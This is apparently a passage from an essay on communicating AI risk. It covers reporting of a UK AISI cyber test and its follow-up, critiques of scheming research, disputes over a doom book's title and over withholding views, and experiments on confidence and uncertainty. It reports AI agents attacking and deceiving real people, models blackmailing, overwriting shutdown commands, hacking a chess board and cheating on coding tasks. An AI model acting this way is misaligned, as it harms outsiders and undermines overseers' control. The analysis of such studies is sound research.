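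Most of those 19 actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity by one agent, so the number of runs is a better guide to frequency than the number of actions. The models also differed a great deal. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The five other models took none in their 44 runs. The statement "AI agents did this in 8% of runs" is correct, but it doesn't describe any of the models well.

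AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but they also had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs the prompt wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the permitted limits. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

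Many headlines reduced all this to AI "going rogue". Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* and Shivam's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* both reported the 10 runs out of 122 and the test conditions in the article, so only people who stopped at the headline missed them. Constantin's (2026) *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* used "escaped" for two disclosures. Some OpenAI models had reached the internet because of a fault in a test environment, but AISI says explicitly that its own case wasn't an escape. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* shows that the institute's neutral wording could fit in a headline.

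"Rogue" also suggests rebellion, and AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete the task it had been given. The security expert Bruce Schneier prefers "genie behavior", as Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, explains, which suggests a wish granted too literally. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) made the institute responsible, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". Each choice of words assigns blame before the reader has any facts. A sentence that supplies the facts might be:

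In a UK government cybersecurity test, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, though nobody had told them to. The agents had internet access, and misuse filters were turned off.

This is at least as alarming as "AI goes rogue", because it includes the alarming parts of the finding, "real people" and "nobody had told them to", which are missing from the slogan.

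A rate can also mislead if its denominator includes runs in which the model had no opportunity to misbehave. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs and found three in which a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That is about one in 47,000, compared with one in 12 at AISI. But Anthropic's runs were supposed to have no internet access, so a fair rate would count only the runs in which a model could reach outside organisations.

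### Blackmail, shutdown and talking apes

A year before the incident, Summerfield and colleagues at AISI had criticised the way their field reports such behaviour. They examined studies of scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want the system to have, and compared them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and stories like this convinced many people that apes could learn language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

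Summerfield and colleagues find four faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory, and language that attributes more of a mind to the model than the evidence supports. In one chess study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They accept this as good evidence of hacking, but the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and those could simply be bad chess.

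Summerfield and colleagues also criticize two widely publicized tests. In one, Anthropic's blackmail test, a model working for a fictional company found emails showing that an employee who might block its objective was having an affair, and used this to blackmail him. They say Anthropic admits in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways to meet the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The test shows that a model can produce blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use.

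In the shutdown test, researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them midway to shut down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model with two conflicting instructions may waver between them. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert but also told it that another was better, it might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. The comparison works for the basic version of the test, but it is less convincing for the runs in which models overwrote the command after researchers had explicitly told them not to, since that instruction should have settled the conflict.

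Summerfield and colleagues' objection to mental language is easiest to apply to "deception". They reserve the word for a system that gives someone false information while keeping an accurate picture itself. AISI wrote in its 2026 report that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task", but conceded that it couldn't be certain to what extent the agent took the situation for a fictional test. By that standard, AISI had established that real people received false information, but not yet that the agent had deceived them. The standard is hard to keep, and Summerfield and colleagues themselves write that a model in another study "believed" it would be retrained.

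### Rare cases and high stakes

Safety researchers have a serious reply, which is that they are looking for the worst case, and one case can be enough to justify action. An airline that finds a crack in one wing inspects the fleet before it knows how common cracks are. If scheming could be catastrophic, they argue, the field should accept weaker evidence for it than for a harmless quirk.

Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can reveal possible dangers, but answer that a single case may be a fluke until someone repeats it. They also think that people who adjust their reading of the evidence to the size of the danger will drift into groupthink and damage the field's credibility. Much of this dispute disappears once a speaker separates what she believes from what she recommends. High stakes are a reason to act on weak evidence, but they don't make the evidence stronger. A 1% chance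 of disaster can justify expensive precautions, so a speaker can recommend them and still report the chance as 1%.

The incidents of 2026 strengthened the safety researchers' case. In the blackmail test, the researchers had written the route to misconduct into the story. Nobody wrote one for AISI's agents, and their targets were real, so it is now much harder to argue that models do such things only in contrived fiction. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had been accused of fearmongering over their own disclosures, a charge that is harder to make against AISI, a government institute. But the agents were doing hacking exercises with their filters off and pursuing an assigned task, so the incidents don't show that a model has a hidden goal of its own.

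In August AISI couldn't say how likely the behaviour was in other conditions, but in October AISI (2026) published a follow-up on why it had happened. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers also edited the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the attack rate didn't fall. This is much closer to the repeated, controlled work that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for.

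The Indian Express' headline, however, did not mention that the people in these repeats were simulated. Mythos 5 often concluded this in its written reasoning, so a defender could say that the model was right. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that its reasons were invalid, and that it had reasoned the same way in July, when the people were real.

### A checklist for one sentence

A communicator who wants to repeat a test result can check it against six questions:

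1. What did the system do, described without guessing at its motives?
2. Did it happen in ordinary use, in a test or in a simulation?
3. How many runs were there, and in how many could it have happened?
4. What is the comparison: an earlier model, a person, or the same model in other conditions?
5. What had people told the system to do, and which safeguards were off?
6. What do the testers say that the result doesn't show?

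Reassuring claims need the same treatment. In August 2025, news outlets reported that an MIT study had found that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The podcaster Rob Wiblin calls this a myth and says that dozens of publications repeated it and that it contributed to a fall in technology shares. Anyone repeating the figure should first have asked what counted as failure.

The headline of The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) is good to practise on because it names the action but answers few of the other questions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) supplies most of the missing details. The target was a simulated company network with no human defenders, and the models' safeguards were off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.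 A fault in the network also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

The time taken depends on the run. The Jakarta Post gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, while Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours. Some omitted details would make the result more worrying. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks better tools or a bigger budget could improve the models' performance.

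The claim "OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test" could be rewritten as "In every completed run of a UK government test, two OpenAI models with their safeguards off broke into a simulated company network that had no human defenders. An older model failed every time."

The second version is more than four times as long, but an editor with room for only ten words could still write "OpenAI models break into simulated network with no human defenders".

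## How confidently to speak

A speaker who has reported a test result accurately must still decide how firmly to state her conclusion. Critics who call AI-risk outreach overconfident use that word for three different faults. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each announce that advanced AI will kill everyone. Ann thinks the chance is 20%, so she has said more than she believes. Ben is certain, but his evidence supports only a 20% chance. Carla's research concerns a kind of system that nobody has built yet. She left that out to keep her talk short, and some of her listeners came away afraid of the chatbots on their phones.

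Ann and Ben both overclaimed, which means saying more than the evidence, or one's own belief, supports, but only Ann was dishonest. Telling Ben to speak candidly wouldn't help, because he already does. A critic could expose Ann by comparing her talk with what she says in private. With Ben, the critic would have to argue about the evidence, and with Carla, he would have to ask her listeners what they understood.

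### The dispute over a book title

Critics have made all three complaints about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. Raemon, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, answers them in *The title is reasonable*, starting with what the book claims. It claims that if anyone, anywhere, builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with roughly today's understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The claim gives no date and doesn't predict that anyone will succeed in building one.

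The title's claim is conditional, which makes it easier to accept than it sounds. Suppose a reader is 95% sure of the claim but sees only a 20% chance that anyone will build such a system with such methods. She would then put the chance of extinction by this route at 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. Raemon points out that people can, without disagreeing with the title, expect a much better understanding of AI, a different way of building it, or companies that stop in time. The Argument's largely critical review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, accepts the title but bets that nobody will manage to build "it".

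Yudkowsky and Soares say in their online supplement that their book's title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, although a doctor might conceivably save him. But they call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, so this explanation only slightly weakens the title's claim. The friend also knows what poison does and can tell that the shout is shorthand, but someone who sees the title in a bookshop lacks that background. As The Argument notes, even fewer people will check the online material than will finish the book.

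Raemon rejects the charge of exaggeration because Yudkowsky and Soares have written consistently for years that they believe what the title says. That is a good answer to anyone who puts them in Ann's position. Raemon is less confident than they are, but he thinks their confidence is reasonable given what they know.

It is harder to settle whether the evidence supports that confidence. The Argument's review says the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states". It says the book argues at length for three premises: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroyed humanity as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. It says the book barely defends two others: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

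The conclusion that everyone dies needs the first four premises, while the last concerns what to do. A reader who is 90% sure of each of the four, given the ones before it, should be only 66% sure of them all (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Raemon argues in the book's defence that it often gives several reasons for the same step, so a reader who rejects one still has the others. If a step has three independent reasons, any of which would be enough, and each has a 50% chance of being right, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one is right. But the reasons in a single book are rarely independent, and extra reasons for one step don't help with a step the book doesn't defend.

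Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are much harsher in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work with AI, so the worldwide ban the book proposes would threaten their business. They complain that the chapter with the main argument spends about 800 words on a dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, while citing almost no research on real models. The online supplement does list real misbehaviour, including blackmail in a constructed test, cheating on coding tasks and excessive flattery of users. Yudkowsky and Soares take these as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and thoroughly human.

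Barnett and colleagues also argue that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a model's bad behaviour as evidence for the theory, but when a model is friendly, they say that its developers trained it to seem so. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who shares home-made cookies plans to poison the office. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody repeatedly trained the co-worker until she shared cookies. Friendliness that developers have trained into a model is weak evidence about what the model would do with more power. But it isn't evidence of danger, and it can't justify moving from ignorance to near certainty that the theory is right.

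The book compares training with evolution, which produced human tastes that would have been hard to predict, such as the taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can change only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a model's network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, and a child raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

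One commenter on the essay replied that some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, so its absence today proves little. Another thought the dispute over alien drives missed the point, since a human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster just by being selfish. In 2026, after the essay appeared, AI agents attacked outside targets. These attacks make it harder to treat serious misbehaviour as a rare quirk, though the agents were pursuing assigned tasks.

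Raemon wishes the book had mentioned one of its authors' reasons for confidence. MIRI held workshops where mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, tried to work out how to make an AI that lets people correct its mistakes, and nobody came up with a really good idea. MIRI concedes that the workshops didn't exhaust the possibilities, but readers can't judge how much confidence the workshops justify if they never hear about them.

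Yudkowsky and Soares may not need near certainty to justify the ban. The Argument compares their position to grounding a plane that has a 50% chance of crashing, then investigating. The reviewer finished the book unsure whether developers could shape an AI's wants well enough to keep people alive, but still concluded that nobody should be building superintelligence. If a 50% risk is enough to justify the ban, the difference between 50% and 99% matters more for Yudkowsky and Soares's credibility than for their policy.

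Raemon is most sympathetic to the complaint that the title oversimplifies. He agrees that outreach tends to favour the sensational, though he thinks there is also a strong bias towards assuming that things will be fine. He would welcome somebody arguing in public that everyone probably dies if anyone builds it, but that it's hard to know. He thinks a 1950s book called "Nuclear War would kill us all" would have been wrong, but he wouldn't have called its authors unreasonable if they had explained that a milder outcome would still wreck civilisation. That defence depends on people reading past the cover. Someone who sees only the title could think it predicts that a company will succeed soon, or that "it" means the next chatbot. Finding out whether many people read it that way would take a survey.

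### When silence misleads

A speaker can also mislead by withholding, which means leaving out a relevant belief so that the audience predictably forms a wrong picture. For example, an adviser who thinks AI development should stop is withholding if she praises a law on safety reports and lets a minister conclude that she considers the law sufficient.

Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, accused much of the AI safety field of doing this. They were writing while AI companies were adopting responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards or pause once its models reach specified levels of danger. AGI, in their argument, is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The argument has these steps:

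1. Many people in AI safety believe that a saner world would already have stopped progress towards AGI, and that if it continues there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies.
2. They don't say so publicly, because they expect to lose influence, and they endorse milder policies much more loudly.
3. Politicians, journalists and others therefore conclude that the field sees an acceptable way to continue.
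4. Hiding beliefs in a way that predictably makes people believe false things is lying, whatever the intention.
5. People who lie to gain influence are lying for personal gain, even if they plan to use the influence well.
6. The tactic also fails, because each silent person makes it more costly for the others to speak.

Leahy and Alfour conclude that people should publicly state their true beliefs about grave matters. For the third step of their argument, they rely on their own experience of hearing many times that they held a minority view within the field.

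Several of the people they had in mind denied the first step. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling and whom the essay accused of the "loudest silence", replied that he had never hidden his views. He wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023) that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce the risk more than even very good company policies would. But he thought such a pause would be costly and politically difficult, and he didn't want it to be the only option. He thought very good scaling policies, backed by international regulation, could cut the risk by perhaps a factor of ten.

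Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, objected that the essay treats different kinds of pause as the same. If companies stop training larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving, they can advance rapidly as soon as the pause ends. He thought a real pause would require chip makers such as Nvidia to "mostly shut down", which would be extremely difficult. He roughly estimated his own p(doom) at 35%, but thought that well-implemented scaling policies required by a regulator could reduce the risk to below 5%. Someone who holds that view and campaigns for regulation isn't concealing support for a pause.

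Other replies suggested that the first step was partly right. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said he would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years. He still opposed pressuring people to say such things in public, because he believed that climate scientists had helped their cause by stating the risk and that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had harmed it. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, said the world would pause if it were up to him, but was less sure about a partial pause. Even Christiano wrote that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately until people were better prepared. These researchers often shared Leahy and Alfour's view of an ideal world, but disagreed about which policy to support in the actual one and whether the public needed to hear about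 the ideal one.

The fourth step met a different objection. The top reply to Leahy and Alfour on the Effective Altruism Forum was that people don't normally call this lying. Someone who would like a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't misrepresent her preference. Daniel Filan, commenting on LessWrong, found the definition too broad. If he doesn't mention in a brief chat that he takes an iron supplement once a week, people will predictably assume he takes none, but he hasn't lied to them. An omission is a fault only if it matters to the listener's decision. A belief that current AI development has a one in ten chance of killing everyone clearly matters to a legislator's decisions.

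The accusation of personal gain is the weakest part of the essay's argument. Joe Collman, who agreed with much of the essay, pointed out that by this reasoning any useful step towards an altruistic goal would count as selfish if it also gave the person influence. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, added that an accusation of bad faith makes discussion almost impossible, because nobody can then take the other side's words at face value. He also asked Leahy and Alfour to disclose any connection with Control AI, a group campaigning against responsible scaling. The group had not named anyone on its website, but later identified its director there as someone who also worked at Conjecture, Leahy's company.

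The sixth step has better support. In the discussion under *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Eli Tyre drew on conversations with policy workers he had while evaluating grants. He thought many of them argued for regulation by warning that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They believed this but were more worried about an AI takeover, which they expected officials to find harder to take seriously. Tyre didn't consider this lying unless somebody asked them directly, but he was troubled that officials might never get a serious warning from the people best placed to give one.

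He also found that established policy workers discouraged newcomers from speaking freely. If amateurs present a policy badly, congressional staff may associate it with fools, which puts a better-prepared group at a disadvantage when it brings the same policy six months later. Tyre thought this effect was real and had heard, second-hand, of someone in Washington who lost standing by admitting a fear of superintelligence. But this fear would sound much less strange if 50 people from respected institutions stated it openly. The first person to speak stands to lose the most, so everyone can reasonably wait for someone else, and officials keep hearing that hardly anyone is worried.

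At a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters mentioned catastrophic projections and asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, began with "I don't know" and moved on to measures that would help whether AGI was near or far. Oliver Habryka thought this badly misrepresented what Matheny believed. Arthur Conmy first read the question as one about timing, which Matheny had answered, but later agreed that he seemed to have intentionally avoided discussing the risk. These are guesses about Matheny's beliefs and intentions. Tyre suggested Matheny could have said that forecasting this is difficult, but his best guess was that the catastrophic concerns were credible, which would have been honest even for a very uncertain person.

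Most of these cases need only one more sentence. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that a speaker can say what would solve the problem and then name the policy she thinks most likely to work in practice. "I'd prefer a global stop, but I don't expect one, so I support this law" is short enough for a minister's briefing. Christiano worried that the phrase "responsible scaling" could give people a false sense of security, and thought it reasonable to complain that a company causing a 1% risk of extinction isn't being responsible.

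### Soares's case for speaking plainly

Leahy and Alfour mostly argue that silence is wrong. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that it is also unnecessary. Soares thinks listeners notice embarrassment, so a speaker who treats her fear as shameful teaches them to do the same. He recalls urging guests at a dinner to speak their minds to an elected official. Their boldest remark was that future AI might help Iranians with nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, including a superintelligence that wiped out humanity, and that it could start in as little as three years.

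Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what one thinks is the main problem, which he says a speaker can do politely. He approves of someone saying "this is your most likely cause of death" if they believe it. He disapproves when someone who considers the danger substantial says that it deserves attention "even if" the chance is very small. That speaker has withheld her estimate and may also have chosen a bad argument. A commenter reported that many critics already think the case for AI safety rests on a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, and regard that argument as a rhetorical trick.

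Soares's best evidence is the response to his book, which he acknowledges is selective. Most of the AI workers and elected officials he approached declined to comment, and famous people rarely replied to unsolicited emails. But of about seven national security professionals, five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. This is surprising support for a book with that title, and it counts against the assumption that serious people will recoil. Still, the sample is small, and it measures only willingness to endorse a book. An endorser might admire the warning without having understood the argument or knowing the best objections to it.

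Both sides can cite California's failed AI safety bill, SB 1047. Soares had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction and to include stronger penalties. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that national politicians who opposed AI regulation had never understood that extinction was the issue, because they talked about competition with China and protection for big companies. He thinks a bill sounds "fishy" if it responds to a threat to everyone's life with annual reports. He admits that both explanations fit the veto, so it doesn't show which is right.

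A commenter who rejected the claim that everyone will die still agreed with much of Soares's advice. She can say without embarrassment that the threat is real and that society should do more about it. Another commenter warned against treating a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't, because the listener may feel he is being taken for an idiot and keep his objections to himself. Soares accepted this and said that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. He also recommends asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies don't. That is a fair reply to someone who calls the concern a fringe view, but a sceptic could ask the same question about distinguished scientists who share his doubts.

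### Experiments on confident advisers

Soares's advice assumes that confidence persuades. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) tested something close to this in three experiments. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the reasonably well calibrated one. They took his extreme estimates as a sign that he knew more, and in the third experiment they also thought that he had been right more often. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic. Wake Forest University (2001) reported that in similar experiments with 24 stocks, two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

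Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found the opposite when people could see who had been wrong. Their participants read invented eyewitness testimony. An error greatly damaged a witness's credibility if the witness had sounded confident, and damaged it less if the witness had sounded unsure.

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tries to explain why the two sets of results differ. In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant then heard from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Confident advisers were on average 95% sure that the weight fell within a particular ten-pound range, while unsure advisers were on average 30% sure. Each adviser was either right five times in a row or wrong five times in a row, and participants learned the correct weight after each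 guess. At the end, they rated the adviser's credibility.

| Adviser | Average credibility rating |
|---|---|
| Right and confident | 4.00 |
| Right and unsure | 3.67 |
| Wrong and unsure | 2.84 |
| Wrong and confident | 2.23 |

Confidence raised the ratings of accurate advisers and lowered those of inaccurate ones. It had no significant effect on whether people followed the advice.

In the second study, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied whether participants could find out if the adviser was right. They measured influence by how far a participant moved towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 of the 20 pounds, or 75% of the way.

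| Could participants learn whether the adviser was right? | Average movement towards a confident adviser | Average movement towards an unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, for free | 72% | 63% |
| Only by paying | 77% | 54% |
| No | 93% | 60% |

The difference in the first row isn't statistically significant, but the other two are. When people couldn't check, they followed wrong advisers about as often as right ones (79% against 77%). Advisers' confidence also made people less curious. When checking meant giving up one of the lottery tickets they could earn, 53% of those with an unsure adviser checked at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one.

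It was reasonable for the participants to trust confident advisers more. An adviser who says 30% is telling them to rely on her less, and in ordinary life confident people are often more likely to be right. This rule works as long as speakers report their confidence honestly, so a speaker who overclaims can exploit it.

Gaertig and Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) distinguishes how confident an adviser sounds from how certain the advice is. Across 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people thought worse of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't mind advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that participants did dislike it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably". It also quotes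 the researchers' conclusion that advisers gain from speaking with confidence, "but not from communicating false certainty".

That conflicts somewhat with Price and Stone's finding that students preferred the more extreme of two people who both gave probabilities. The difference may depend on the audience. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively judge a moderately confident adviser more expert than a highly confident one. It also finds that advisers can seem more expert by being surer of some predictions than of others, even if their average confidence falls. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares may gain from being confident that a superintelligence would kill everyone while offering only guesses about when it will arrive.

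### Speaking when nobody can check

A claim about extinction can't be checked soon, so it resembles the case in the last row of the second table, where confidence had the most influence and accuracy had none. An overconfident speaker might never face the loss of credibility that Tenney and colleagues found. The same is true of a chief executive who assures the public that his company's AI is safe. Neither audience can easily protect itself, so the speaker has to check her own claims. She could ask an informed opponent to point out where the talk is more confident than the evidence justifies, and compare each sentence with what she would say privately to a colleague.

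The experiments probably exaggerate how freely a public speaker can overclaim. Participants guessing a stranger's weight had no opinion to defend, and no rival adviser contradicted the first. An AI-risk speaker faces listeners who already have opinions and rivals who dispute what she says. She also usually makes more immediate claims, about test results or next year's models, which people can check. If she is overconfident about these and turns out to be wrong, listeners may well trust her less about extinction too, though Sah and colleagues didn't test whether distrust spreads from one subject to another.

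It would help to make the parts of the argument that people can check easy to check, and to vary the confidence from one claim to the next. A speaker with a p(doom) of 20% could say:

"I think there's about a one in five chance that AI kills everyone. Nobody can check that number yet, and some well-informed people would give a much lower or much higher one. I'm much more confident that no company can show that its methods would control a system far more capable than today's, and you can ask the companies about that."

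She gives a number instead of saying that she isn't sure. Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest that this will do her little harm, but Sah and colleagues' results suggest that she might have persuaded her audience more by saying that AI will kill everyone.

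## How stating uncertainty affects understanding and trust

A speaker who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 20% ought to add that the figure is rough, but she may fear that listeners will then dismiss both the figure and her. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) quote the US National Academies' view that "as a rule, people dislike uncertainty", and note that scientists, journalists and doctors often leave it out for fear of this reaction.

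Trust in a number is different from trust in the speaker who gives it. People who learn that a number is rough should trust it less, and a speaker who wants them well informed should welcome that. This harms her only if they also decide that she is incompetent or dishonest. Recchia, Moser and Freeman (2024) explain in *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* that admitting uncertainty may make someone seem more honest but less competent. In one earlier study they cite, a source that discussed the uncertainty in its numbers seemed more honest to 66% of participants.

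### Gaps, disagreement and imprecision

Audiences also react differently to different kinds of uncertainty. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a commentary for health officials, distinguish three:

- **A gap in knowledge** is something nobody has found out yet, such as how to check which goals an AI system has.
- **Disagreement** means that experts or sources of data contradict each other, as when one leading scientist warns of extinction and another dismisses it.
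- **Imprecision** is the margin of error around a number, such as METR's confidence interval for a model's time horizon.

In experiments, presenting uncertainty as disagreement has done more harm than presenting it in other ways. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed 48 experiments in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*. Most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility, came from experiments that presented uncertainty as disagreement, which never had a positive effect. Error ranges and probabilities had only positive or neutral effects. In an earlier experiment with 2,247 Americans, reported in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (2019), Gustafson and Rice mostly found no effect from any kind of uncertainty, though disagreement occasionally had a small negative effect.

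A newer analysis found less favorable results for ranges. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and examined credibility and people's attitudes separately. Neither disagreement nor imprecision affected credibility, but both slightly worsened attitudes, by 0.12 and 0.15 standard deviations respectively. Admitting a gap in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations. These effects are tiny, since a fall of 0.15 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 44th.

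### Numeric ranges and vague warnings

Van der Bles and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of how people respond to stated imprecision, with four online experiments on 4,249 people in the UK and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a numeric range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group saw the number with a statement that there was some uncertainty and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants rated how uncertain the number seemed and, on seven-point scales, how much they trusted it and the people who wrote the report.

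| What participants read | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and vague warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain, but the small fall in trust, from 4.52 to 4.31, wasn't statistically significant. The vague warning lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point, even though it described the same figures. The range showed that the unemployment figure was unlikely to be off by more than about 5%. Readers of the warning had to guess how large the error might be, and many seem to have guessed something much worse.

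In the pooled data from the four online experiments, ranges slightly lowered trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague warning. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source (0.03), while the warning lowered it by 0.21.

Small changes of format also affected trust. In the third experiment, 1,200 people read one of eight versions of a news story in which unemployment had fallen by 116,000. A range in brackets after the estimate didn't significantly lower trust in the number. Trust did fall when the story gave the range without the estimate, or wrote the margin as "±99,000". The phrase "an estimated 116,000" didn't lower trust, but only because readers of that version thought the number just as certain as readers of the plain one did. Writing "an estimated" therefore probably doesn't warn readers that a number is uncertain.

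The fourth experiment used an immigration figure because unemployment figures are rarely controversial. Its 1,050 participants matched the UK population in age, gender and region. The vague warning lowered trust in the figure from 3.90 to 3.28, while the numeric formats didn't significantly lower it. No format affected trust in the civil servants responsible for the figure.

In the BBC experiment, the website randomly showed readers of a live story in October 2019 an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range rated the figure slightly more uncertain (3.56 against 3.31) but trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did. Unlike most such experiments, this one used a real story from a real news organisation, but only readers who clicked on an invitation took part, and about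 three quarters of them were men.

Stating uncertainty did not significantly increase trust in any of the five experiments. This work therefore gives no more support to the hope that candor will earn trust than to the fear that it will lose trust.

### Why a wider range barely changed perceptions

The second experiment, with 877 people, tested whether a wider range makes a number seem less certain. Participants saw the original unemployment range, a range half as wide, or a range twice as wide. Perceived uncertainty differed little between the groups, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

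One likely reason is that each participant saw only one range and had nothing to compare it with. Few people know whether an error of 71,000 is large for an unemployment count. Half that error is about 2% of the total and double is about 10%, and all three ranges may look minor beside a figure of nearly 1.5 million. Readers learn from the range that the number isn't exact, but they can't easily judge how inexact it is.

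That can't be the whole explanation, because perceived uncertainty also hardly differed between participants who read that the number could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower, and everyone knows that "a lot" is more than "slightly". People seem to react mainly to being told about uncertainty at all. If so, a p(doom) of "5% to 40%" might sound no less certain than "15% to 25%", and a speaker whose range is very wide should say that it is.

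Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, tested understanding directly. Americans and Norwegians read about a trial of whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID-19, then chose which of four statements best matched the precision of the result. Between 0% and 4% of those who saw no margin of error chose correctly. Adding a margin of error raised this to between 21% and 36%, depending on the country and the rest of the text, although random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

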